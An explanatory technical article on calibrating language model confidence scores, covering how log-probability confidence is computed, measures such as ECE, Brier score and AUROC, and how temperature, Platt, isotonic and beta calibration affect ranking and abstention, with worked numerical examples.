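# Calibration of language model confidence: what rescaling log-probabilities changes about correctness and abstention

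## What a language model's confidence is and how it is calibrated

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word, or an answer letter) that could come next. Those probabilities can serve as a measure of confidence in the model's answers. Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy: of the answers that carry a confidence of 80%, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

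$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence.

Modern networks are often poorly calibrated, usually because they are overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of an old design, whose average confidence closely matched its accuracy, with a 110-layer network that was more accurate but whose average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. They suggest that training causes this overconfidence, though they don't claim to have proved it. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the negative log-likelihood by raising the probabilities it gives to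 the right labels.

Language models show the same fault. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that the models' confidence was often close to 0 or 1. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave rounded probabilities of 1.00 to respiration and 0.00 to photosynthesis, the correct answer.

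Post-hoc calibration adjusts a model's confidence scores without changing the model. It uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit a function that converts raw scores into calibrated ones, then applies that function to the scores of new answers. It is an open question whether this also changes how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and how well they correspond to abstention, when the model or a rule placed around it withholds an answer.

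### From token probabilities to a confidence score

The last layer of the network produces one real number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

The logarithm of $p_k$ is the token's log-probability, and any confidence score computed from the probabilities of the answer tokens is a log-probability confidence.

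Confidence is simplest to define for multiple-choice questions. The prompt lists the options under letters, and the confidence comes from the token probabilities at the position where the answer letter belongs. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) keep only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescale them to sum to 1, and take the largest as the confidence. This is the same as a softmax over those four logits alone.

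The rescaling discards how much probability the model gave the listed options in total. If a model gives A a probability of 0.02, B 0.01 and the other letters zero, its confidence in A becomes 0.67, even though 97% of its probability was on tokens that aren't answer options. The confidence also depends on which options are listed. *Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that classifies computer logs by choosing among listed options, and stresses that the model's probabilities hold only for the options supplied, because adding or removing one changes the problem.

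An answer of several tokens needs a rule for combining them. The natural one is the product, since the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token times that of each later token given those before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

In logarithms the product becomes a sum. Its weakness is length. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81; ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, though the model was no less sure at any step. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities and take the exponential of the mean,

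$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\Big),$$

which gives 0.9 in both cases. Nikas and colleagues use a length-normalised likelihood of this kind for open-ended answers. The average has the opposite fault. Take a ten-token sentence in which nine tokens have probability 0.99 and the tenth, the one that names the year, has 0.2. The mean comes to 0.84, and the single doubtful token, on which the truth of the sentence depends, hardly shows. The product would be 0.18.

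Neither formula accounts for paraphrase, because both measure the probability of one string of words and a question usually has many correct strings. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a question describes a person who practised for months before a driving test. The model gave the correct option a probability of 0.04 when it was worded "devoted" and 0.94 when it was worded "dedicated". To partly correct for this, they translated each option into another language and back, then added up the probabilities of the resulting variants before comparing options.

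Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model about its own answer. A second prompt contains the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The confidence, called P(True), is the probability of the token "True", often divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This method reduces the paraphrase problem, because "devoted" and "dedicated" can both get a high probability of "True", and the formula no longer includes the answer's length. But it requires a second pass through the model, and the result depends on the wording of the second prompt and on any general bias the model has towards one of the two words.

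Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase that a model writes as ordinary text when asked how sure it is. Unlike all the scores above, it doesn't require access to token probabilities.

### Who can see log-probabilities in late 2026

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read every logit, but users of the leading hosted models mostly cannot. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests can include log-probability parameters only if they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models the guide recommends, do not.

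OpenAI's previous generation of models returned log-probabilities inconsistently. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user surveyed the models and found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when the user requested two or more alternatives. Another user later obtained 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from its smaller version.

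Anthropic's layer for accepting requests written for OpenAI's interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns the field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. On Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash still did. A reply, apparently from Google staff, called this the intended behaviour for all 3.X models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user wrote that 2.5 had stopped returning them too. The only evidence for xAI is a setting in Pydantic's client library that requests log-probabilities, which does not prove that the current Grok models return them.

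Hosted models that return log-probabilities do so for only a short list of tokens. OpenAI's interface returns at most the 20 most likely at each position. If an answer option is missing from the list, its probability is unknown but no higher than that of the last token listed. Treating it as zero overstates the confidence in the other options. The error is usually small with 20 entries but can be larger with two. For example, if the list shows only A at 0.50 and B at 0.26, rescaling over those two gives A a confidence of 0.66. But C and D might hold the remaining 0.24, in which case A's confidence should be 0.50. Rescaling over options is impossible when the interface returns only the chosen token.

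Much of the research on log-probability confidence therefore applies directly only to open-weight models and to a shrinking set of hosted ones.

### Measures of a confidence score

To show how the measures work, suppose a model answers ten questions with two options each. Five answers have a confidence of 0.99, and four are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.90, and two are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Since few answers share exactly the same score, the calculation groups them into $M$ bins of equal width. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins, each including its upper edge, and define

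$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ the total, and acc and conf the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example the gaps are $0.99 - 0.80 = 0.19$ and $0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50$. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.345.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

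$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score here is 0.343. It is close to the ECE only by coincidence, because the Brier score measures more than calibration. Giving all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, their overall accuracy, would result in an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.240. Giving the first five 0.8 and the other five 0.4 would also result in an ECE of zero, but a Brier score of 0.200. The second Brier score is lower because those confidences are more informative.

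Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the score's scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10, and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24 = 0.708$. The flat score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

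Two more quantities describe what happens when a system withholds its doubtful answers. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, set out the standard scheme, in which the system answers when its score reaches a threshold $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate among those:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}}{n}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}}.$$

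With $\tau$ at 0.95, the example has a coverage of 0.5 and a selective risk of 0.2; answering everything would raise the risk to 0.4. Varying $\tau$ across its range traces the risk–coverage curve, and the area under it summarizes performance across all thresholds, with lower values better. The scores affect the curve only through their order. Luo and colleagues therefore call calibration neither sufficient nor necessary for good selective prediction, because badly scaled scores can still rank every right answer above every wrong one, and perfectly calibrated scores can fail to do so.

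### The standard calibrators

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution and lowers the confidence, while a $T$ below 1 does the opposite. As $T$ grows, the confidence falls towards $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of options. The option with the largest logit remains the most probable, so accuracy doesn't change. When only log-probabilities are available, they can replace the logits, because the two differ by a constant that cancels in the softmax. Jiang and colleagues do this with the log-probabilities of whole candidate answers.

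The usual way to fit $T$ is to choose the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled examples. This means searching over a single number, which takes Guo and colleagues a fraction of a second. Betthauser and colleagues try 121 values between 0.25 and 4. One can also choose the $T$ with the lowest ECE. The two criteria can give different values, since log-likelihood is computed from each answer separately and ECE only from the averages of bins.

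Platt scaling starts from a single score for the chosen answer, such as its logit or log-probability, and fits a logistic curve to it:

$$q = \sigma(a s + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The slope $a$ and the intercept $b$ come from a logistic regression in which the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. John Platt introduced the method in 1999 to get probabilities from support vector machines, which are classifiers whose raw outputs are not probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling on questions with two options is Platt scaling with the intercept fixed at zero. The intercept matters when a model is wrong more often than right at some level of confidence, because it lets the calibrated score fall below one half.

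Isotonic regression finds the function $f$ that minimises $\sum_i (f(s_i) - y_i)^2$, requiring only that $f$ never decreases and not that it follows a particular curve. The standard algorithm sorts the answers by score and starts with each distinct score as its own block, whose value is the share of right answers in it. Wherever a block has a higher value than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and recalculates the share. It repeats this until the values never decrease, which produces a step function. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan brought the method to classifier scores in 2002, a year after they proposed histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin.

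Beta calibration, which Nikas and colleagues credit to Kull and colleagues (2017), lies between the logistic curve and the staircase. It takes a score $s$ between 0 and 1 and has three parameters:

$$q = \sigma\big(a \ln s - b \ln(1 - s) + c\big), \qquad a, b \ge 0.$$

The fit is again a logistic regression, with $\ln s$ and $-\ln(1-s)$ as its two inputs. When $a$ equals $b$, the formula reduces to Platt scaling of the logit $\ln(s/(1-s))$, and with $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$ it leaves the score unchanged. Unequal values of $a$ and $b$ let the curve bend differently near 0 and near 1. A score of exactly 1 has no finite logit, which is a practical problem when most of a model's scores are at the maximum.

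A more flexible method can calibrate worse than a simpler one. Guo and colleagues, who introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method, compared it with alternatives on image and text classifiers. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, ECE was 16.5% before calibration. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, which extends Platt scaling with a full matrix of parameters, raised it to 25.5% because its thousands of parameters overfitted a small sample. On two movie-review classifiers, however, isotonic regression did slightly better than temperature scaling.

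Because of that failure, a calibrator's ECE has to be measured on a separate test set, since a correction generally looks better on the answers used to fit it than on new ones. The calibrator also has to be fitted on examples that the model wasn't trained on. The model has already learned the right labels for its training examples, so its high confidence on them looks justified, and a calibrator fitted to them would change little. Calibration therefore needs three separate sets of examples: one to train the model, one to fit the calibrator and one to measure the result.

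Held-out data must also resemble the data the model will run on, as Guo and colleagues explicitly assume. Betthauser and colleagues tested a case that violates this assumption by fitting one temperature on familiar sources and applying it to a logging system excluded from training and calibration. Before rescaling, the model's confident errors on that system comprised 2,105 missed anomalies and 84 false alarms. Rescaling removed almost all of the confident false alarms but left most of the confident misses.

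### The ten answers after rescaling

For a two-option question, temperature scaling divides the logit of the confidence by $T$. With $T = 4$, the logit of 0.99 falls from 4.60 to 1.15, which lowers the confidence to 0.759, and the logit of 0.90 falls from 2.20 to 0.55, which lowers it to 0.634. The gaps between confidence and accuracy shrink to 0.041 and 0.234, so ECE drops from 0.345 to about 0.137. The ranking of answers by confidence, including ties, doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.708. Betthauser and colleagues note that any positive temperature preserves this ranking on two-option tasks, but not always with three or more options.

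The table sets this beside other treatments of the same answers, with ECE computed over ten bins.

| Treatment | Five answers, four right | Five answers, two right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.345 | 0.343 | 0.708 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 4 | 0.759 | 0.634 | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.708 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 12 | 0.595 | 0.546 | 0.030 | 0.232 | 0.708 |
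| Platt scaling | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.708 |
| The same score for all | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.500 |

The row for $T = 12$ shows how fitting a temperature by ECE can mislead. At that temperature both scores fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the average confidence of 0.57 is close to the accuracy of 0.60. One group is underconfident and the other overconfident, so their errors partly cancel. When the gap is measured separately for each group, it averages 0.176, which is wider than at $T = 4$. The Brier score also gets slightly worse. Maximizing log-likelihood on these answers would give a temperature of about 5.3, with an ECE of 0.149.

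Platt scaling reaches an ECE of zero with a slope of about 0.75 and an intercept of about −2.05. Two parameters can always match two groups exactly, so only new answers could show whether the curve generalizes. Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling can give the chosen option on a two-option question a confidence below 0.5. A confidence of 0.4, for example, means that the other option is more likely to be correct.

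Before scaling, a confidence threshold of 0.95 accepts the first five answers, one of which is wrong. After scaling with $T = 4$, the same threshold accepts none. Lowering it to 0.7 brings back the same five answers, including the wrong one.

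## What calibration can and cannot do to the ranking of answers

In the ten-answer example, temperature scaling and Platt scaling reduced the calibration error but left AUROC at 0.708. Any calibrator that applies one strictly increasing function to a single score leaves AUROC unchanged, because answers with higher scores still have higher scores afterward. Some common calibrators don't work this way and can improve or worsen the ranking of answers.

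### Why a strictly increasing function preserves the ranking

Let $s_i$ be the raw score of answer $i$ and $f$ a strictly increasing function. For any two answers,

$$s_i > s_j \iff f(s_i) > f(s_j), \qquad s_i = s_j \iff f(s_i) = f(s_j).$$

AUROC depends on nothing but these comparisons. If $R$ is the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big),$$

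where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Replacing every $s$ with $f(s)$ changes none of the terms, so AUROC stays the same.

The coverage–risk curve and the area under it also stay the same. A threshold of $\tau$ on the raw scores accepts the same answers as a threshold of $f(\tau)$ on the calibrated ones, so every point on the old curve is also on the new one. Conversely, if a threshold on the calibrated scale accepts at least one answer, and $k$ is the lowest-scoring answer it accepts, then a raw threshold of $s_k$ accepts the same set. Only the threshold for each point changes, as in the ten-answer example.

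Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, discuss an apparent counterexample. One version of the error detector DOCTOR rejects an answer when its odds of being wrong, $(1-p)/p$, exceed a limit. Those odds fall as the confidence $p$ rises, so the rule is equivalent to rejecting answers with low confidence. Yet the original DOCTOR paper reported different performance for the two rules. Cattelan and Silva suspect numerical imprecision, because the evaluation used a limited number of thresholds and spaced them differently for each score. Rounding can cause a similar problem. In single precision, two different probabilities within $10^{-8}$ of 1 both round to exactly 1, which creates a tie between them.

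### Temperature scaling with more than two options

Temperature scaling acts on all the logits, not only on the winner's. Let $r_j$ be the probability of rival option $j$ divided by the probability of the chosen option, both before scaling. The confidence at temperature $T$ is then

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j r_j^{1/T}}.$$

With two options there is only one rival, so confidence falls as $r$ rises at every temperature, and the order of the questions can't change. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested this case on seven benchmarks in which a model decides whether to flag content as unsafe. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and got values between 2.7 and 9.0. On the other half, ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, while the order of the items and the coverage–risk curve stayed the same.

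With three or more options, the sum depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the rivals. Two four-option questions can then swap places:

| Question | Rivals' probabilities relative to the winner | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.526 | 0.460 |
| B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.320 |

Question A has one close rival and two negligible ones, while B has three moderate rivals. At $T = 4$ the formula takes the fourth root of each ratio, which raises 0.25 to 0.707 and 0.0001 to 0.1, but 0.9 only to 0.974. B's sum grows from 0.75 to 2.12, while A's grows only from 0.90 to 1.17. The order flips at a temperature of about 1.17, so even a mild correction can change the ranking. The swap raises AUROC if only A's answer is right and lowers it if only B's is.

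As $T$ falls towards 0, the closest rival outweighs all the others in the sum, so the ranking depends on how far the winner's logit is ahead of the second-highest. As $T$ grows, $r_j^{1/T}$ approaches $1 + (\ln r_j)/T$, and the ranking comes to depend on the winner's average lead over all its rivals. The winner's lead over its closest rival is 0.11 logits in A and 1.39 in B, but its average lead is 6.18 in A and 1.39 in B. If the winner's lead over the closest rival, the next closest and so on is larger in one question at every place, that question has the higher confidence at any temperature, so the two questions cannot swap.

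Rescaling can change the ranking substantially when there are many options. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tuned each method on 5,000 images and tested it on 45,000 others. They measured the area under the risk–coverage curve, normalised so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one. For the network EfficientNet-V2-XL, the area was 0.440 with the raw confidence. A temperature fitted by likelihood lowered it to 0.351, and a temperature chosen to minimise the area itself lowered it to 0.196. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the three values were 0.184, 0.185 and 0.184.

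Ranking EfficientNet's answers by the gap between the two highest logits gave 0.194, almost the same as the best temperature. No temperature can change the order of those gaps. The match fits the low-temperature limit above, because a temperature well below 1 removes the influence of the hundreds of unlikely classes and leaves mainly that of the second most likely class. Cattelan and Silva found that the networks whose ranking improved tended to be underconfident, and suggest that these networks give too much probability to the least likely classes. Overconfidence, the usual reason for temperature scaling, did not cause the poor rankings.

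Across all 84 networks, the likelihood-fitted temperature gave an average gain of 0.037. That average counts only gains above 0.01 and treats losses as zero, so it can't show how often temperature scaling did harm. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and report that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC. Cattelan and Silva describe the same work as finding that selective prediction improved for some models and got worse for others. Temperature scaling can have either effect because fitting a temperature by likelihood doesn't optimise the ranking.

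The change is probably much smaller on four-option questions, because there are only three other options and one of them often has most of the remaining probability. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied one temperature to all languages in two multilingual four-option tests. For the model Aya on one of the tests, ECE fell from 24.4% to 15.4%, while AUROC stayed at 68.31%. AUROC was also unchanged to two decimal places for the other model and on the other test.

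Such an exact match is surprising for a four-option softmax. It would follow automatically if the calibrator worked only on the winning probability, but the paper is unclear about whether it did. The main text describes the calibrator as taking confidence scores as input, while the appendix describes it as rescaling logits. The result is therefore weak evidence about the size of the four-option effect. A claim that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged on questions with four or ten options is at best approximately right, and a study can check it by recomputing AUROC after scaling. The log classifier of Betthauser and colleagues uses one temperature for both a two-option anomaly test, where scaling can't change the ranking, and a choice among 130 attack techniques, where it can.

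For open-ended answers, the effect of temperature on the ranking depends on where it is applied. Dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax changes each token's probability by an amount that depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary at that position, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, so the order of two answers can change. Dividing the log-probability of the complete answer by $T$ turns $P$ into $P^{1/T}$, which is strictly increasing in $P$ and therefore preserves the order.

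### Ties from isotonic regression

Isotonic regression never reverses two answers, but it can give them the same value. Suppose a calibration set has forty answers at four score levels:

| Raw score | Answers | Right | Value after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

Answers at 0.8 confidence were right less often than answers at 0.7, so the algorithm merges the two levels into one block with an accuracy of 0.6.

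The effect on AUROC is easiest to see on the ROC curve, from which the measure takes its name. Lower the threshold step by step from the highest score, and plot the share of right answers accepted so far against the share of wrong answers accepted so far. AUROC is the area under this curve. Each score level adds a straight segment with the slope

$$\frac{\text{right answers at this level}}{\text{wrong answers at this level}} \times \frac{|W|}{|R|},$$

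so more accurate levels have steeper segments. If accuracy falls at every step down in score, the segments become steadily flatter and the curve bulges upwards. A level that is more accurate than the one above it causes a dent. Merging the two levels replaces their segments with a straight line between the outer ends, which fills the dent. Once isotonic regression has merged every such pair, the curve is the upper convex hull of the original: the lowest curve without dents that never passes below it.

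On the answers used for fitting, isotonic regression can therefore raise AUROC but never lower it. In the example, AUROC rises from 0.702 to 0.727. Fifty pairs combine a right answer at one of the two middle levels with a wrong answer at the other. The raw score ordered 15 of these pairs correctly. Isotonic regression ties all 50, and each tie counts as half, so they now contribute 25 instead of 15.

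New answers can reverse this gain. Suppose the dent arose by chance in a small sample, and in the next forty answers the 0.8 level has seven right and the 0.7 level five. The raw score now has an AUROC of 0.753, but the calibrator still ties the two levels, which lowers AUROC to 0.727. Zhou and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on 15,000 held-out examples for one test and 12,000 for the other, and AUROC fell by 0.14 to 0.58 percentage points across the four combinations of model and test. When they fitted a separate curve for each language to an improved score, with about 1,000 examples per language on the larger test, AUROC for LLaMA3 fell from 72.9% to 69.1%. Smaller samples produce more accidental dents, so the calibrator creates more unnecessary ties.

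Ties also limit the choice of coverage. In the example, thresholds on the raw scores can give coverages of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, but after calibration no threshold gives 50%. A system can avoid both problems by reporting the isotonic value as the probability and using the raw score to order answers that share it. Histogram binning can also reverse the order of answers, because it doesn't require a non-decreasing function. On the calibration set above, it would give the 0.8 level a value of 0.5 and the 0.7 level a value of 0.7.

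### Negative slopes in Platt scaling

Platt scaling preserves the order only if its slope is positive. A slope of zero gives every answer the same probability, and a negative slope reverses the ranking, which turns an AUROC of $x$ into $1 - x$. Which sign of the coefficient reverses the ranking depends on how the formula is written. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses $1/(1 + e^{wf + b})$, where $f$ is the model's confidence, so a positive $w$ reverses the order.

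Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the scores, and its slope is negative whenever right answers have a lower average score than wrong ones, even if AUROC is above 0.5. Suppose four right answers have log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −6, and four wrong answers are all at −0.5. The right answer scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. But the −6 pulls the right answers' average down to −1.58, below the wrong answers' −0.5, so the fitted slope is negative and AUROC drops to 0.25. Log-probabilities are prone to this because they have no lower limit, and a correct answer in unusual wording can have a very low one. Temperature scaling can't reverse a two-option ranking, because $T$ has to be positive. Where a negative slope would fit best, the fitted temperature grows without limit and pushes every confidence towards one half.

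Some raw confidence scores tend to rank wrong answers above right ones. Zhou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.216 for a distilled DeepSeek model on Korean questions and 0.235 for Qwen2.5 on Yoruba. If this pattern held on new questions, a calibrator with a negative slope would reverse the ranking and raise the first figure to 0.784. But the DeepSeek model got only 11 of 1,000 Korean questions right, and Qwen2.5 got only 20 of 1,000 Yoruba questions right, while guessing would get about 250. Accuracy so far below chance suggests a fault in how the model answered or how the test read its answers. A calibrator that learned to reverse the ranking could then make it worse as soon as someone changed the prompt.

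### Calibrators that use more than the score

The invariance proof assumes that every answer's score goes through the same function. A calibrator that also uses the question's subject, language or content can give different probabilities to two answers with the same score, and can rank a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one.

Suppose a model answers ten geography questions with a confidence of 0.7 and gets nine right, then answers ten law questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets five right. AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.262, because the model is more confident in the subject it is worse at. Calibrating each subject separately would change the confidence to 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for law, which raises AUROC to 0.738. AUROC within each subject stays at 0.5, so the whole gain comes from ranking geography answers above law answers. That requires knowing which subject the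 model is better at, which the original scores didn't show.

The effect of calibrating each group separately on AUROC depends on how a study averages its results. If it computes AUROC for each group and then takes the mean, a strictly increasing calibrator for each group can't change the result. If it pools all the answers first, the result can change a great deal. Zhou and colleagues fitted one temperature per language to their improved score, and AUROC for LLaMA3 rose from 72.9% to 73.4% on one test and fell from 75.6% to 75.0% on the other. They describe their results as averages across languages. If that applies to AUROC, the changes must come from something other than comparisons between languages, such as the reordering of four-option questions.

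Adaptive temperature scaling gives each question its own temperature, which it calculates from the question's logits. Cattelan and Silva use a related method, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ from the logits $z$ and divides the result by its own length:

$$z' = \frac{z - \mu}{\tau\,\lVert z - \mu \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

One method takes the largest normalised logit as the confidence score. The denominator in the normalisation works as a temperature that differs from question to question. The method uses only the logits, but it uses more of the information in them than the winning probability alone provides. It lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalised area from 0.440 to 0.169, but raised VGG16's from 0.184 to 0.202. Post-hoc methods brought considerable gains for 58 of the 84 networks. For the rest, the raw confidence was already the best score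 tested.

Logit normalisation can repair the ranking of answers when there are 1,000 classes, but it is unsuitable for two-option questions. Subtracting the mean turns two logits that differ by $d$ into $d/2$ and $-d/2$. Dividing by the vector's length then cancels $d$, so every question gets the same score and AUROC falls to 0.5.

Better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration either. In Cattelan and Silva's tests, the likelihood-fitted temperature gave the best calibration but improved the ranking only slightly. Among the methods that still produced probabilities, the one that improved the ranking most did little for calibration and sometimes made it worse.

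Zollo and colleagues propose selective recalibration, which takes its extra information from the network's embedding, the internal vector that represents the input. A second model uses the embedding to select which predictions to reject, while a Platt or temperature calibrator adjusts the confidence of the rest. Training fits both at once to minimise calibration error among the accepted predictions, with a penalty that holds the share of accepted predictions at a chosen level. In their experiments on medical images and image classification, the method consistently gave lower calibration error than selection or recalibration alone.

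Abstaining to improve calibration differs from ordinary abstention, which aims to improve accuracy. Zollo and colleagues describe two groups of predictions with a confidence of 0.7, one of which is right 99% of the time and the other 70%. A selector trained for accuracy would keep the first group. One trained for calibration may reject it and keep the second, whose confidence matches its accuracy. Ranking all right answers above all wrong ones gives the best accuracy at every level of coverage. There may be no single best ranking for calibration, because whether a prediction helps depends on which others the system accepts.

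Replacing the score can improve ranking more. Zhou and colleagues computed the answer's probability at intermediate layers as well as the last one, then averaged the probabilities from the layers that were best calibrated for each language. Before any rescaling, this raised AUROC for LLaMA3 from 64.1% to 72.9% on one test and from 69.0% to 75.6% on the other. Aya's AUROC barely rose on the first test and fell three points on the second. The new score contains different information, so it can be better or worse than the old one at separating right answers from wrong ones.

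### Perfect calibration without any ranking

The flat score of 0.6 in the ten-answer example had an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Any model that always reports its average accuracy gets the same result. Its ECE is zero because confidence equals accuracy in the only bin that holds answers, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied. On new questions, its ECE is the gap between the old accuracy and the new one, which is small if the new questions are similar to the old ones.

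Galil and colleagues compare two imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Model A has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, while model B has an ECE of 0.4 and an AUROC of 1. An investor could avoid all losses with model B by ignoring every prediction with a confidence of 0.4. With model A, each trade has a 5% risk of loss, and the investor cannot use the confidence to tell which trades will fail.

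Model B scores its right answers 0.6 and its wrong answers 0.4. Calibration can map these scores to 1 and 0, which lowers ECE to zero and keeps the perfect ranking because the mapping is strictly increasing. Model A gives every answer the same score, so no function of that score can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A low ECE after calibration is therefore compatible with any AUROC from 0.5 to 1, and a study that reports only ECE does not show whether the confidence is useful for abstention.

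### Which statistics change under rescaling

Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores does not change statistics that depend only on their order. These include AUROC, the coverage–risk curve, Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, the Mann–Whitney U statistic, and Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which psychologists have long used to measure how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy. The function can change statistics that depend on the distances between scores, such as ECE, the Brier score, log-likelihood, Pearson correlation and the $R^2$ of a linear regression.

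A set of thirty answers shows the difference. Two of the ten answers with a raw confidence of 0.9 are right, as are five of the ten with 0.99 and eight of the ten with 0.999. Calibration replaces the three scores with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The middle column of the table uses the log-odds of the raw confidence, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which can be calculated without labelled examples.

| Statistic | Raw confidence | Log-odds of raw confidence | Calibrated confidence |
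|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| Spearman correlation with correctness | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Pearson correlation with correctness | 0.443 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| $R^2$ of a linear regression on the score | 0.196 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.447 | not a probability | 0.190 |
| ECE | 0.463 | not a probability | 0 |

Calibration raises $R^2$ from 0.196 to 0.240 without changing the ranking. On the raw scale, 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same number, so a straight line can't fit the rise in accuracy from 50% to 80% between them. Calibration spreads the scores out, and so does taking log-odds, which here gives the same $R^2$ to three decimal places. A higher $R^2$ after calibration may therefore mean only that a straight line fits better on the new scale. This matters when researchers use regression to measure how well confidence predicts whether a model abstains.

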